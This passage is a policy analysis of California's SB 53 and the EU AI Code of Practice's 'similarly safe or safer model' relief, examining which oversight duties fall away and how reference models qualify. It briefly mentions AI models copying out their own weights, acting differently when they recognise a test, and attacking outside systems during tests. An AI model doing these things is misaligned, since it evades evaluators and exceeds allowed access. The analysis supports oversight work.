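Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis of the successor bill, quotes part of his veto message. In that part, he agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations.

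### SB 53 and the "substantially modified" model

Early versions of SB 53 contained two clauses loosely related to the exemption. In the version of 8 July 2025, a large developer had to publish how, "if at all", it excluded some models from its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. The developer still made that judgment itself. The other clause, which was close to a reference-model provision for paperwork, let a developer reuse an answer from an earlier transparency report if the reasoning had not materially changed.

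Neither clause is among the framework and reporting duties in the law California enacted on 29 September. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The exclusion clause had probably lost its purpose. The July version applied to a large developer's foundation models in general, including small ones, so developers needed a way to leave out the harmless ones. Legislators had since excluded models below the compute threshold and simplified the disclosures, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September version.

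The enacted law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it used these two thresholds to do so. A developer cannot avoid the law's duties by showing that its model is weaker than another developer's.

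Under the law, an earlier model affects only whether a developer must publish a new transparency report. A developer must publish one when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but not for smaller updates. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

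Under SB 1047, a developer had the full duties unless it made a case for an exemption. SB 53 instead requires a developer to report on an update only if the change is large enough. The relief is also much smaller, because a large developer that skips a transparency report must still follow its framework, report critical safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

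The two rules also differ in that the exemption depended on how capable a model was, while the trigger depends on how much it has changed. Birch would need a report under SB 53 because it is new, however weak it is. A rebuilt version of an old model could need one even if every change had made it safer. But a small change can matter a great deal. In 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which they warned might be unreliable, with OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning. GPT-4 had apparently been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), but fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about 65 million times fewer, could begin to change its behaviour. A developer that defined "substantially modified" by the amount of extra training could miss the changes that matter most.

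Gradual change is harder to deal with. Suppose a model scores 30 on a test of dangerous biological skill when its developer publishes a report, and each of the next ten updates adds three points. The developer's framework treats a rise of five points as substantial. If the developer compares each update with the one before, the score reaches 60 without another report. If it compares each update with the last version it reported on, the second update needs a report because the score has risen six points. AGORA's text of the law refers only to an "existing" model, which could mean either the previous update or the last reported version.

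Publication provides some discipline, since outsiders can read a large developer's criterion and object to it. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the ban on false statements doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lax criterion and following it.

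## How the idea entered the EU Code, and which duties it lifts

On 14 November 2024, shortly after the veto of SB 1047, the Commission published the first draft of the EU Code (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft proposed that outside experts assess the most advanced models, and commenters disagreed sharply about this. As a compromise, the drafters exempted models that were similar enough to ones already on the market. Over the following months, they turned this exemption into the Code's reference-model provision.

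### From "similar models" to "similarly safe or safer models"

A survey on the first draft drew 354 responses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) summarises the dispute over outside assessment in notes beside the revised text. Some respondents wanted stricter rules, while others wanted assessment to be entirely voluntary. AI companies argued that the field of outside evaluators was not yet mature, that the assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might turn into a system of official pre-approval. Other groups insisted on mandatory outside testing before release.

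The drafters kept outside assessment but required it for a given risk only if a developer lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself or couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. Showing that the model was similar to one already on the market was enough to establish that it added no risk. No request for a comparison between models appears in the notes, so the drafters may have come up with it themselves.

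The December draft lightened the rules for similar models in two other ways. A developer could rely on what it knew about a similar model and test the new one in less depth. It could also argue for a less detailed Model Report if the new model was both "significantly behind the state of the art" and much like models already available in the EU.

Two models counted as similar only if they matched in nine respects, including architecture, training data, computing power, capabilities and safeguards. They had to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risks. A developer that was unsure could ask the AI Office. This definition would have excluded Dogwood, the invented biology model from the Californian example, because of its unusual training data. It would probably also have excluded the most obvious candidate for relief, a smaller and cheaper version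 of an accepted model, because companies train such versions with less computing power. The developer of a smaller version would have needed other evidence that the model added no risk.

The drafters were much less strict about the reference model. For outside assessment, it could be any model with systemic risk on the EU market. In the preamble, they justified relief by pointing to models that companies had deployed safely "without significant systemic risks materialising". A model could therefore serve as a reference because it had not yet caused serious harm, even if nobody had assessed its risk and accepted it. That is weak evidence of safety for a model that has been on the market for only a few months. The drafters partly tightened the conditions in the final text.

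The drafters published the next version on 11 March 2025, after 336 responses to the December text, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required developers to take "safe originator models" into account when they analysed a model's risks. The term suggests a parent model from which the new one descends, though the commitment left the details to separate measures. Outside evaluation remained prominent, and the British trade association techUK (2025) highlighted the need for independent experts to evaluate models with systemic risk. The drafters also dropped the numerical targets attached to many of the December measures and strengthened the reporting duties instead, which made developers' written reasons more important.

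In the final text of 10 July 2025, Samwald and colleagues called the accepted model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The words "or safer" mean that a clearly weaker version can now qualify without matching its reference in size or computing power.

The drafters also changed which duties the comparison affected. They removed the relief that allowed shallower internal testing and less detailed reports. They also dropped the offer to settle doubtful cases by asking the AI Office, and the rule that a company without enough expertise needed outside assessors even for a similar model. But they extended the relief to three duties that had applied to similar models in December: giving outside evaluators access after release, reassessing the model every six months and publishing information about it. According to the December notes, few respondents had objected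 to access after release. The final text has no explanatory notes, so it is hard to tell why the drafters lifted that duty for similar models.

### The duties that fall away

The Code compares models separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for one risk but not for another. Cedar, another invented model, failed the Californian comparison because of its lead in coding. Under the Code, that lead might rule it out only for cyber offence, and it could still qualify for chemical and biological weapons.

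The largest saving comes before release, when Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified outsiders, as well as the developer's own staff, to evaluate a model for each systemic risk unless the model is similarly safe or safer. If Cedar qualified for every risk except cyber offence, its developer would need outside evaluators only for that risk. Samwald and colleagues suggest keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days and allowing at least 20 more for most evaluations, so the exemption could save about eight weeks for a company that starts looking late.

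A developer that goes ahead without qualified evaluators because it couldn't find any must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer of a similarly safe model doesn't have to make this adjustment, but it must build a safety margin into its comparison with the accepted model.

Measure 3.5 normally requires a developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its model after release. They get the most capable version on the market and, where available, its chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). They also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because a finished product may refuse to help with a weapon even though the underlying model is able to. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings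 by more than 30 business days. If a model is similarly safe or safer for a given risk, its developer doesn't have to provide this access for that risk. The developer must still monitor the model in other ways, such as collecting user feedback or watching public forums for signs of misuse.

Measure 7.6 requires developers to update the Model Report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, and each update is based on a new full assessment of the model's risks. A model is exempt only if it is similarly safe or safer for *every* systemic risk that its developer has identified, so Cedar's lead in coding alone would keep the duty in place.

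The relief from the six-month deadline is also of limited use. The deadline applies only to a company's most capable models, which rarely include a weaker version of its flagship. Two other exceptions cover models that haven't changed since the last report and models that the developer will surpass with a more capable one in less than a month. The relief mainly helps a company whose best model has changed a little and is no riskier than an older model or one from another developer.

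The remaining relief is from the publication duty in Measure 10.2. This measure requires a developer to publish summaries of its Model Reports and of its Framework, the document that sets out how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risk, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The developer doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model. It can withhold the Framework summary only if all its models qualify as similarly safe or safer. A company that uses its own model as the reference would rarely meet this condition, because the original reference normally has no earlier model to be compared with.

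Unlike Measure 7.6, Measure 10.2 doesn't specify that the model must qualify for every identified risk. On a literal reading, Cedar's developer could withhold the whole summary, including the part on cyber offence, because Cedar qualifies for the biological weapons risk. That would be a strange result, and under the recitals the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It makes more sense to require the model to qualify for every risk, or to let the developer leave out only the parts on risks for which the model qualifies.

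### The duties that remain

Most of the Code still applies to a similarly safe or safer model, as the table shows.

| Duty | Other models | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Yes, if the developer can find qualified evaluators | No, for each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No, for each risk on which the model qualifies |
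| New assessment and Model Report every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models, with two exceptions | No, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | No |
| Published summary of the Framework | Where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | No, if all the developer's models qualify |
| Written justification of the comparison | No | Yes |
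| Risk identification, scenarios and modelling | Yes | Unchanged |
| State-of-the-art internal evaluations | Yes | Unchanged |
| Decision on whether the risks are acceptable | Yes | Unchanged |
| Safety mitigations | Yes | Unchanged |
| Security mitigations | Yes, unless the model is less capable than an open-weight model | Unchanged |
| Model Report for the AI Office | Yes | Unchanged |
| New assessment when something undermines the old one | Yes | Unchanged |
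| Serious incident reporting | Yes | Unchanged |

This relief is far narrower than the Californian exemption, which also reduced the duty to report stolen weights. Under the Code, however safe its model is, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

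The developer also can't reuse the reference model's assessment. Measure 1.2 lets it avoid repeating parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" if they are still appropriate, but this covers only earlier assessments of the same model. A new model therefore has to go through the full process, including a fresh decision on whether its risks are acceptable.

The Code is not entirely clear on whether a developer can reduce its internal assessment of a similarly safe model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer may have to complete parts of the assessment that it had previously "exempted and/or reduced", but no measure expressly allows a reduced internal assessment. The phrase may be left over from the earlier drafts, which did allow shallower testing. A developer could cite it to justify lighter internal work, but the argument would be weak without a supporting measure.

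A developer that uses the lighter rules must also justify in its Model Report why the reference model counts as safe and why the new model passes the comparison (Measure 7.3(1)(h)). If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain which exception it relied on. The AI Office receives both explanations, but the public may see neither, because the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report.

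### Losing the outside checks

Each of the lifted duties lets people outside the company examine its work. Evaluators can test the model before and after release, the AI Office can read regular updates, and the public can read the summaries. The company itself decides whether its model qualifies for relief, so if it gets the comparison wrong, some of the people most likely to notice the mistake lose a chance to catch it.

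Developers therefore repeat their own tests but can skip outside tests. This seems backwards, because a company's own tests are more likely to repeat an old mistake.

In the earlier example, a company recorded biology scores of 40 for model A and 38 for model B, when both models were actually over the danger line. An outside evaluator with better elicitation might have found B's true score before release, or one with access to the version without safeguards might have found it afterwards. A reader of the published summary might have noticed that the testing was thin. If B qualifies as similarly safe for this risk, its developer doesn't have to bring in either evaluator, and it may not have to publish the summary.

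The AI Office would still receive the Model Report, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report includes the justification, test results and samples. The Office can ask for more samples and for detailed records of the evaluations, which the developer must keep for at least ten years. The Commission can enforce the rules through requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

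How much this helps depends on what went wrong. If a company left out an obvious benchmark or overlooked a new tool that makes its model more dangerous, a competent official could spot the problem in the justification. But in the biology example, the company reasons soundly from wrong measurements. The official would see a score of 38 for the new model and 40 for its reference, which a valid comparison could also show. To find the error, the official would have to question how the testers elicited the model's abilities or have somebody retest the model.

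The report may also arrive too late to prevent harm. A developer has to provide it by the time it places the model on the market, and doesn't need the AI Office's approval to go ahead. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later. The developer first provides an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but can leave out the detailed justification of the comparison. The delay may not matter much for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, since the developer can withdraw it. But if the model is open-weight, people could download thousands of copies in those three weeks.

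The shortage of evaluators is a better defence of the relief, at least for testing before release. Suppose that evaluators can test ten models a year and find any danger in the models they test, and that companies release five new frontier models and 15 similarly safe ones. Each frontier model has a 20% chance of containing a danger that its developer missed, and each similarly safe model has a 2% chance. Developers therefore miss an average of 1.3 dangers a year. If evaluators spread their tests evenly across both groups, they test half the models and catch an average of 0.65 of those dangers. If they test all five frontier models first and then five of the others, they catch an average of 1.1.

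In this invented example, if there were enough evaluators for all 20 models, testing everything would catch all 1.3 dangers, while testing only the frontier models would catch 1.0. The relief therefore makes most sense while evaluators are scarce. But the drafters didn't tie it to a shortage, so it will continue even if there are eventually enough evaluators.

Excusing similarly safe models from needing an evaluator helps direct scarce evaluators to the models that need them most. The Code's existing exception, which lets a developer proceed if it can't find an evaluator, doesn't do this. If a company with a minor variant were required to have an evaluator, it could book the only qualified team in a field, leaving a company with a much more capable model to go ahead without one.

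The scarcity of evaluators' time is a much weaker reason to lift the other duties. Outside evaluators who apply for access after release can choose which models to spend time on. A summary takes none of their time, and the developer has already written the full report it would be based on. Giving outsiders a version without safeguards does take computing power and creates another way for a dangerous model to leak. Even so, the drafters could have waived outside testing before release but kept access afterwards, which would have let companies release minor variants quickly while still giving outsiders a chance to find a mistake.

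## Which models can serve as the reference under the EU Code

If a reference model is dangerous, a new model can match it closely and be just as dangerous. Appendix 2.1 of the Code therefore restricts which models a Signatory can use as a "safe reference model". A model has to meet all of these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Failing that, it must have completed the full risk assessment and mitigation process, its provider must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
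- The Signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

A Signatory establishes reference status separately for each systemic risk, but Samwald and colleagues refer to "the systemic risks stemming from the model", which means all of them together. Read literally, this stricter wording would disqualify a model as a reference for chemical weapons if there were strong evidence that it is dangerously persuasive. A company could argue that only the risk under comparison matters, since a model's persuasiveness reveals little about its abilities in chemistry.

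### Acceptance by the provider

For a model released after the cut-off, the provider itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it divides each of the four compulsory risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider explains in its Framework how it uses the tiers to decide, and it adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. If it concludes that the risks are acceptable, it can release the model, and that conclusion also helps qualify the model as a reference.

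The AI Office must have received the reference model's Model Report, but Appendix 2.1 does not require an official to read the report or agree with it. Providers submit these reports through an online platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Nobody outside the company may have tested the reference model, because a provider that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none can complete the process without them.

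Receiving the report still has some value. It must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Officials therefore have specific claims to check if they later doubt the model, and the provider will find it harder to change its justification.

The Office has so few staff that requiring it to approve every reference would probably have created a queue. The drafters could have chosen something in between, such as letting a model become a reference 60 days after the Office received its report, unless the Office objected. The provider could have released the model immediately, and only providers seeking lighter rules for later models would have had to wait.

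The Code as drafted sets no waiting period, and a model that qualifies through its Model Report doesn't have to be on the market. A company can submit its flagship's report and, later the same day, release a smaller model with the flagship as its reference. It is less clear whether the flagship can serve as the reference if the company uses the 15-business-day extension for its report, because the Office then has only an interim version, which can leave out the test results. The better reading is that an interim report isn't enough, because Appendix 2.1 refers to the Model Report and the interim version lacks most of the evidence.

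A company that uses a rival's model as the reference also relies on the rival's tolerance for risk. The rival may have set its risk tiers higher, and it sends its full report to the AI Office, not to competitors. The company must still apply its own criteria to the new model, which reduces this reliance, but its case for skipping outside evaluation depends partly on the rival's judgement, which it may not be able to examine.

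### The date rule

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 does not need such a judgement. The AI Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafting chairs named both models and Gemini 2.5 Pro as being on the EU market. All three can therefore be references without any assessment under the Code, if they meet the other conditions. Older models that CSET lists as above the systemic-risk threshold, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can be references on the same terms.

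Grok 4 is a borderline case. xAI introduced it in a livestream on the evening of 9 July in California, when it was the morning of 10 July in Brussels. The Code requires the model to have been on the market "before the publication of this Chapter", so Grok 4's eligibility could depend on a few hours and on whether customers in the EU had access straight away. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, simplifies this to "before July 10, 2025", which would exclude Grok 4 on Brussels time. If xAI can't show that the model was available in the EU before publication, Grok 4 needs the full process and a Model Report, like any later model.

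Only a model version that was available by the cut-off can benefit from the date rule, because the Code's glossary says that "model" means a single version when a Signatory compares models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), in a passage that METR quotes, instead treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and biggest stage of training) as one model. On that definition alone, a much stronger 2026 version of an old model would also count as having been on the market before the cut-off.

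Despite the date rule, providers of these models must still meet the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that providers don't have to retrain an old model if this isn't feasible, but must disclose and justify any missing information. An old model can serve as a reference in the meantime. If its provider withdraws it before the deadline, it may never get an assessment, and nothing in Appendix 2.1 ends its status as a reference for that reason.

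The provider of a model released between 10 July and 2 August 2025 also has until 2027 to comply with the Act, but nobody can use the model as a reference until it has gone through the Code's full process.

### Is the date rule justified?

When the Code came out, no model had completed the process it sets out, so without the date rule none could have served as a reference. A company with a well-tested flagship would have had to assess it again before releasing a smaller version under the lighter rules. This is a good reason for a transitional rule, but the Code sets no end date for it.

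Another argument is that people had already used these models widely without a known disaster. That carries some weight for GPT-4, which had been available for more than two years, but much less for o3 or Claude Opus 4, which had been out for 12 and seven weeks. METR's template describes the relief as being for models comparable to others "with established safety records", but the Code sets no minimum period of use. The date rule is therefore most lenient toward the most capable models, which people had observed for the shortest time.

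The fixed date also keeps this route from admitting stronger reference models as AI improves. New models that must score no higher than one from mid-2025 will be further behind the leading models each time a stronger one is released. The date rule is therefore unlikely to let the first model with a new dangerous ability avoid outside evaluation.

But the widening gap doesn't show that the old models were safe. If o3 could already give serious help with a biological weapon in 2025, stronger models don't reduce that danger. People may also have learned to get more out of o3 since then, with better tools or more computing power per answer.

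A provider that assesses a model under the Code records in a Model Report why it accepted the risks and what would change that judgement. A date-rule model may have no such report, so a company that wants to know whether new tools have undermined the original judgement may find no judgement to consult.

METR took a more cautious approach in a template for companies whose models trail the frontier. The template also uses a dated baseline, such as the frontier of early 2024, but allows lighter measures only for models that score "substantially lower" than the frontier models of that time on low-cost tests for hazardous capabilities. This gap leaves room for error if the old models were more dangerous than anyone realised. The Code lets a new model score the same as its reference, although the Signatory must allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

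The date rule seems reasonable for models like GPT-4 but hard to defend for the strongest models released in the few months before the Code. The drafters could have excluded those models with an earlier cut-off, or ended the rule on 2 August 2027, when providers have to bring their older models into compliance anyway.

There may also be a better solution for models far behind the frontier. A provider can already contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the drafting chairs asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for doing so, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement. If that mechanism worked, some of the models that can use the date rule wouldn't need it, because they would no longer have the systemic-risk duties.

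### When another company's model can qualify

To compare its own model with the reference, a Signatory needs enough visibility into the reference model's relevant architecture, abilities, tendencies, safeguards and "affordances" (such as the tools it can use). The Code assumes that a Signatory has this visibility into any model it developed, and into another company's model if it has all the information, including the parameters, needed to put that model through the full process.

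An open-weight model meets the part of the clause about parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can run it, test it, and train away its safeguards to find out what it can do without them. But a full assessment may also require information about the training data, the training method and how people use the model. Many developers publish only part of this, and nobody can see all the uses of a model that runs on other people's computers. In its template, METR interprets the clause as requiring "access to weights and training details", so downloading the model wouldn't be enough.

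Without this information, the Signatory loses the automatic assumption but can still argue that it knows enough. The case is probably easiest for chemical and biological weapons, where the main question is how much help the model can give, which testers can measure directly. It is harder for loss of control, because a model might behave differently when it recognises a test, and details of its training could reveal a reason for this that the parameters don't. The Signatory must also widen its safety margin to account for what it doesn't know. If it would accept equal scores when both models were its own, it might need its model to score several points lower when the reference is a rival's poorly documented model.

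A model available only through its developer's website or programming interface is a much weaker candidate. Outsiders can run benchmarks on it, but they can't inspect its architecture or reliably separate the underlying model from the filters around it. The developer could share the missing details under a confidentiality agreement, though it has little reason to help a competitor avoid outside testing.

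The date rule makes a large difference for open-weight models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear on the European Commission's list of signatories. An open-weight model that Meta released in 2024 can be a reference without an assessment if it poses systemic risk, was available in the EU and meets the other conditions. One that Meta released in 2026 would need a Model Report, which only signatories to the Code have promised to provide. The Commission asks non-signatories for a different document explaining how they intend to comply with the Act.

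A Signatory might try to get round this by assessing the newer open-weight model itself and sending the Office a report on it. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out, but it is written for companies reporting on their own models. Rather perversely, a barely documented old model may therefore qualify more easily than a carefully tested new one.

### Other grounds for doubt

The remaining condition covers any other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. METR's template lists post-market monitoring and serious incident reports as possible sources. Test results could also be enough. If a model attacked an outside company's systems during a test, as some did in 2026, its status as a reference for loss of control or cyber offence would be in serious doubt.

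For date-rule models, this is the only condition that directly concerns whether their risk is acceptable. It can exclude a model with a known problem, but it does little to exclude a model nobody has examined closely, because a lack of evidence counts in the model's favour. A company also has some incentive not to look for problems in a reference it relies on.

Other parts of the Code reduce this problem. The glossary counts safe reference models as "similar models", and Signatories must consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, when they identify a new model's risks. The Code also gives an incident involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a Model Report. So a company can't treat serious harm caused by its reference model as purely the other provider's problem. The "reasonable grounds" standard should also prevent a company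 from ignoring evidence that any competent provider would take seriously.

### Can a model that used the relief become a reference?

California's drafts expressly let one exempt model serve as the reference for the next. The EU Code doesn't explicitly allow or forbid this. The answer depends on whether a model that did not undergo outside evaluation has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process".

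Appendix 2.2 provides the best evidence that the provider of a similarly safe model hasn't completed the full process. If the model loses its reference, the provider may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, which it can hardly have done already.

A provider could answer that it completed the full process, because it took every step that Measure 1.2 lists. Outside evaluation is part of the analysis, but Appendix 3.5 requires it "unless" the model is similarly safe or safer, so it was never required for this model. The provider could also point to flagship models that went without outside evaluation because their developers looked for evaluators and found none. It would be strange if those models could never be references.

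The provider's best argument is the comparison with providers that can't find evaluators, but only those providers have to account for the resulting uncertainty. A provider that uses the relief relies on the reference model's assessment instead. If the reference model relied on an even older model in the same way, several models could depend on a single outside evaluation of a model that none of them closely resembles.

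For example, suppose Alder has completed the full process and scores 50 on a test of dangerous biological skill. Its developer then makes five more releases, each scoring one point higher than the one before. Assume that the Code allows a difference of one point but not two, that evaluators are available, and that every release meets the other conditions.

| Model | Score | If a model that used relief can't be a reference | If it can |
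|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | Outside evaluation | Outside evaluation |
| Release 1 | 51 | Relief, with Alder as reference | Relief, with Alder as reference |
| Release 2 | 52 | Outside evaluation | Relief, with release 1 as reference |
| Release 3 | 53 | Relief, with release 2 as reference | Relief, with release 2 as reference |
| Release 4 | 54 | Outside evaluation | Relief, with release 3 as reference |
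| Release 5 | 55 | Relief, with release 4 as reference | Relief, with release 4 as reference |

On the stricter reading, outside evaluators test releases 2 and 4, and no release scores more than one point above a model they have tested. On the looser reading, they test none of the five, and release 5 scores five points above Alder.

The company still has to run its own tests and decide whether each release is acceptable. If its danger line is 57 and its scores are accurate, all five releases are below the line and little goes wrong on either reading. But suppose outside researchers have found a way of using these models that adds five points, and the company's testers don't know about it. Release 2 then actually reaches 57, and on the stricter reading an evaluator who knows the new method can catch the problem there. The looser reading lets the company get as far as release 5, which reaches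 60, before anyone outside has to test its models again.

The stricter reading seems better because it fits both the wording of Appendix 2.2 and the Code's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Tolerating a negligible difference also makes little sense if a company can use that allowance with every release. The stricter reading isn't especially burdensome either, because a provider that wants to use a similarly safe model as a reference can bring in the outside evaluators it skipped.

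### When a reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status because new evidence casts doubt on its safety. If it belongs to another company, the Signatory might also lose the access that gave it enough visibility into the model. Any model that relied on the reference then keeps its lighter requirements for six months. Within that time, its provider must either find another safe reference model or treat it as subject to the whole Code and complete everything previously skipped. California's exemption had no equivalent rule.

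Six months should be enough for one model, because searching for evaluators and running an evaluation takes about eight weeks under the Code's suggested timings. Six months could be too short if many models rely on the same reference, as might happen with a popular open-weight model. If ten models needed a biological evaluation and each took four weeks, one qualified team would need about 40 weeks and two teams would need about 20. Providers that couldn't appoint anyone could use the exception for a shortage of evaluators, so some models might never get the outside test that losing the reference was supposed to trigger.

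During the six-month grace period, the provider must still update the Model Report within a reasonable time if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the new model's risks no longer holds. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The grace period matters most when the reference is in doubt but nobody yet knows whether the new model has the same problem.

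The grace period also applies only when the reference model no longer qualifies as a reference. If it still qualifies but the provider discovers that its own model is more dangerous than it thought, the Code gives the provider no extra time. METR's template explicitly applies the full framework to any model whose comparison no longer holds for reasons other than a problem with the reference.

Finding another reference makes sense if the original had a defect of its own, such as safeguards that were easy to remove, but much less sense if the original turned out to be too capable. Suppose that a reference scores 50 and evaluators discover that it can help someone build a biological weapon. A provider whose model also scores 50 might switch to a date-rule model that scores 52. The provider's model would still score no higher than its reference, but the discovery is a good reason to doubt the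 stronger model too, and the provider should have to explain why that doubt is unwarranted.

A Signatory may not know that a rival's model has lost its status. The rival must send the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update, but the Code doesn't require the Office or the rival to warn companies that use the model as a reference. The Signatory Taskforce would be a natural place to share such warnings, since the Office chairs it and the European Commission presented it as a forum for applying the Code consistently.

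Chains would make the delay longer. Suppose the looser reading is correct and Alder loses its status. Release 1 gets six months. If its provider does nothing, release 1 arguably stops being a valid reference only when that period ends, and release 2 then gets its own six months. Release 5 could therefore keep its relief for 30 months after the doubts about Alder arose. A regulator could make a good case that all the deadlines should start at once, because serious doubts about Alder are also reasonable grounds to doubt every model that depends on it. On the stricter reading, the problem would hardly arise, because every similarly safe model would rely directly on a reference that had not used the relief itself.

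## The EU test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A company with a valid reference model still has to show that its new model is no riskier. Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, it does this separately for each systemic risk, and the new model has to meet all of these conditions:

- The company doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario in which the risk could arise, compared with the reference.
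- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The Code compares models on each risk separately, which closes the gap in California's version that the invented biology model, Dogwood, illustrated. To qualify as similarly safe or safer on the risk of biological weapons, Dogwood would have to score no higher than its reference model on biology tests.

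### Risk scenarios

The Code requires a company to write scenarios for every model, describing how each systemic risk might materialise. In one example from METR's template, a malicious person with basic knowledge of biology uses a model's step-by-step guidance to develop a pathogen. In another, a model uses a weakness in the computers that host it to copy its own weights out. For the comparison, the company checks whether the new model adds anything materially different to the reference model's scenarios.

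This can catch a change that test scores would not show. Suppose the reference model is a chatbot, and the new model is slightly weaker but will operate power-grid software without supervision. The new model may do worse on every hacking test, but it could cause an unsupervised failure in a control room, which the chatbot could not.

However, vague scenarios make the condition easier to meet. If the reference's only scenario is that somebody uses the model to build a weapon, almost any later model fits it. Specifying who that person is and which steps they need help with would reveal differences between the models. The Code requires only an "appropriate" level of detail, and its safety margin applies only to the other two conditions.

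### Benchmarks and tolerances

The benchmarks must be relevant to the risk, "at least state-of-the-art" and "light-weight". The Code doesn't define "light-weight", but it presumably means automated tests that take little time and effort to run, as opposed to a study in which volunteers spend weeks in a laboratory. The benchmarks must still meet the Code's full standards for validity, reproducibility and elicitation, because Samwald and colleagues require the company to run them under Measure 3.2. The quick checks that companies run during development don't have to meet those standards. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) interprets the standards as requiring evaluations that target specific risk scenarios and match the way people are expected to use the model. Under that interpretation, a multiple-choice quiz would be hard to defend for a model that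 customers will run as an autonomous agent.

The Code allows two kinds of tolerance. The "negligible margin of error" covers measurement noise. A separate sentence lets the company disregard real but minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. To rely on that sentence, the company has to make an argument about harm, since a small gap in scores isn't enough by itself. The Code puts no number on either tolerance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code more generally for giving too little practical guidance on implementing its risk tiers and thresholds, and that criticism applies to these tolerances too.

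Noise is a bigger problem than the word "negligible" suggests. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and two equally capable models each have a 50% chance of solving any of them. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by luck, is:

> One score: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points
>
> Difference between two scores: √2 × 3.5 ≈ 5 percentage points

Two identical models will therefore often score several points apart. If the company dismisses every gap of up to five points as noise, it will also dismiss some real improvements of that size. To be 95% confident that its new model is no better than the reference, the company would need it to score about eight points lower. With 2,000 tasks, a gap of less than three points would be enough, and comparing the models task by task usually reduces the required gap further. Reading "negligible" as a limit on how noisy the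 test can be makes more sense than reading it as permission to ignore the noise in a small test.

The safety margin works in the opposite direction from the tolerances. It has to be "sufficiently wide" to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference, so a company with a 200-task benchmark should want its model to score clearly below the reference model, perhaps by those eight points. This gives companies a reason to run larger tests, because better measurement lets them justify a narrower margin.

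### Known differences

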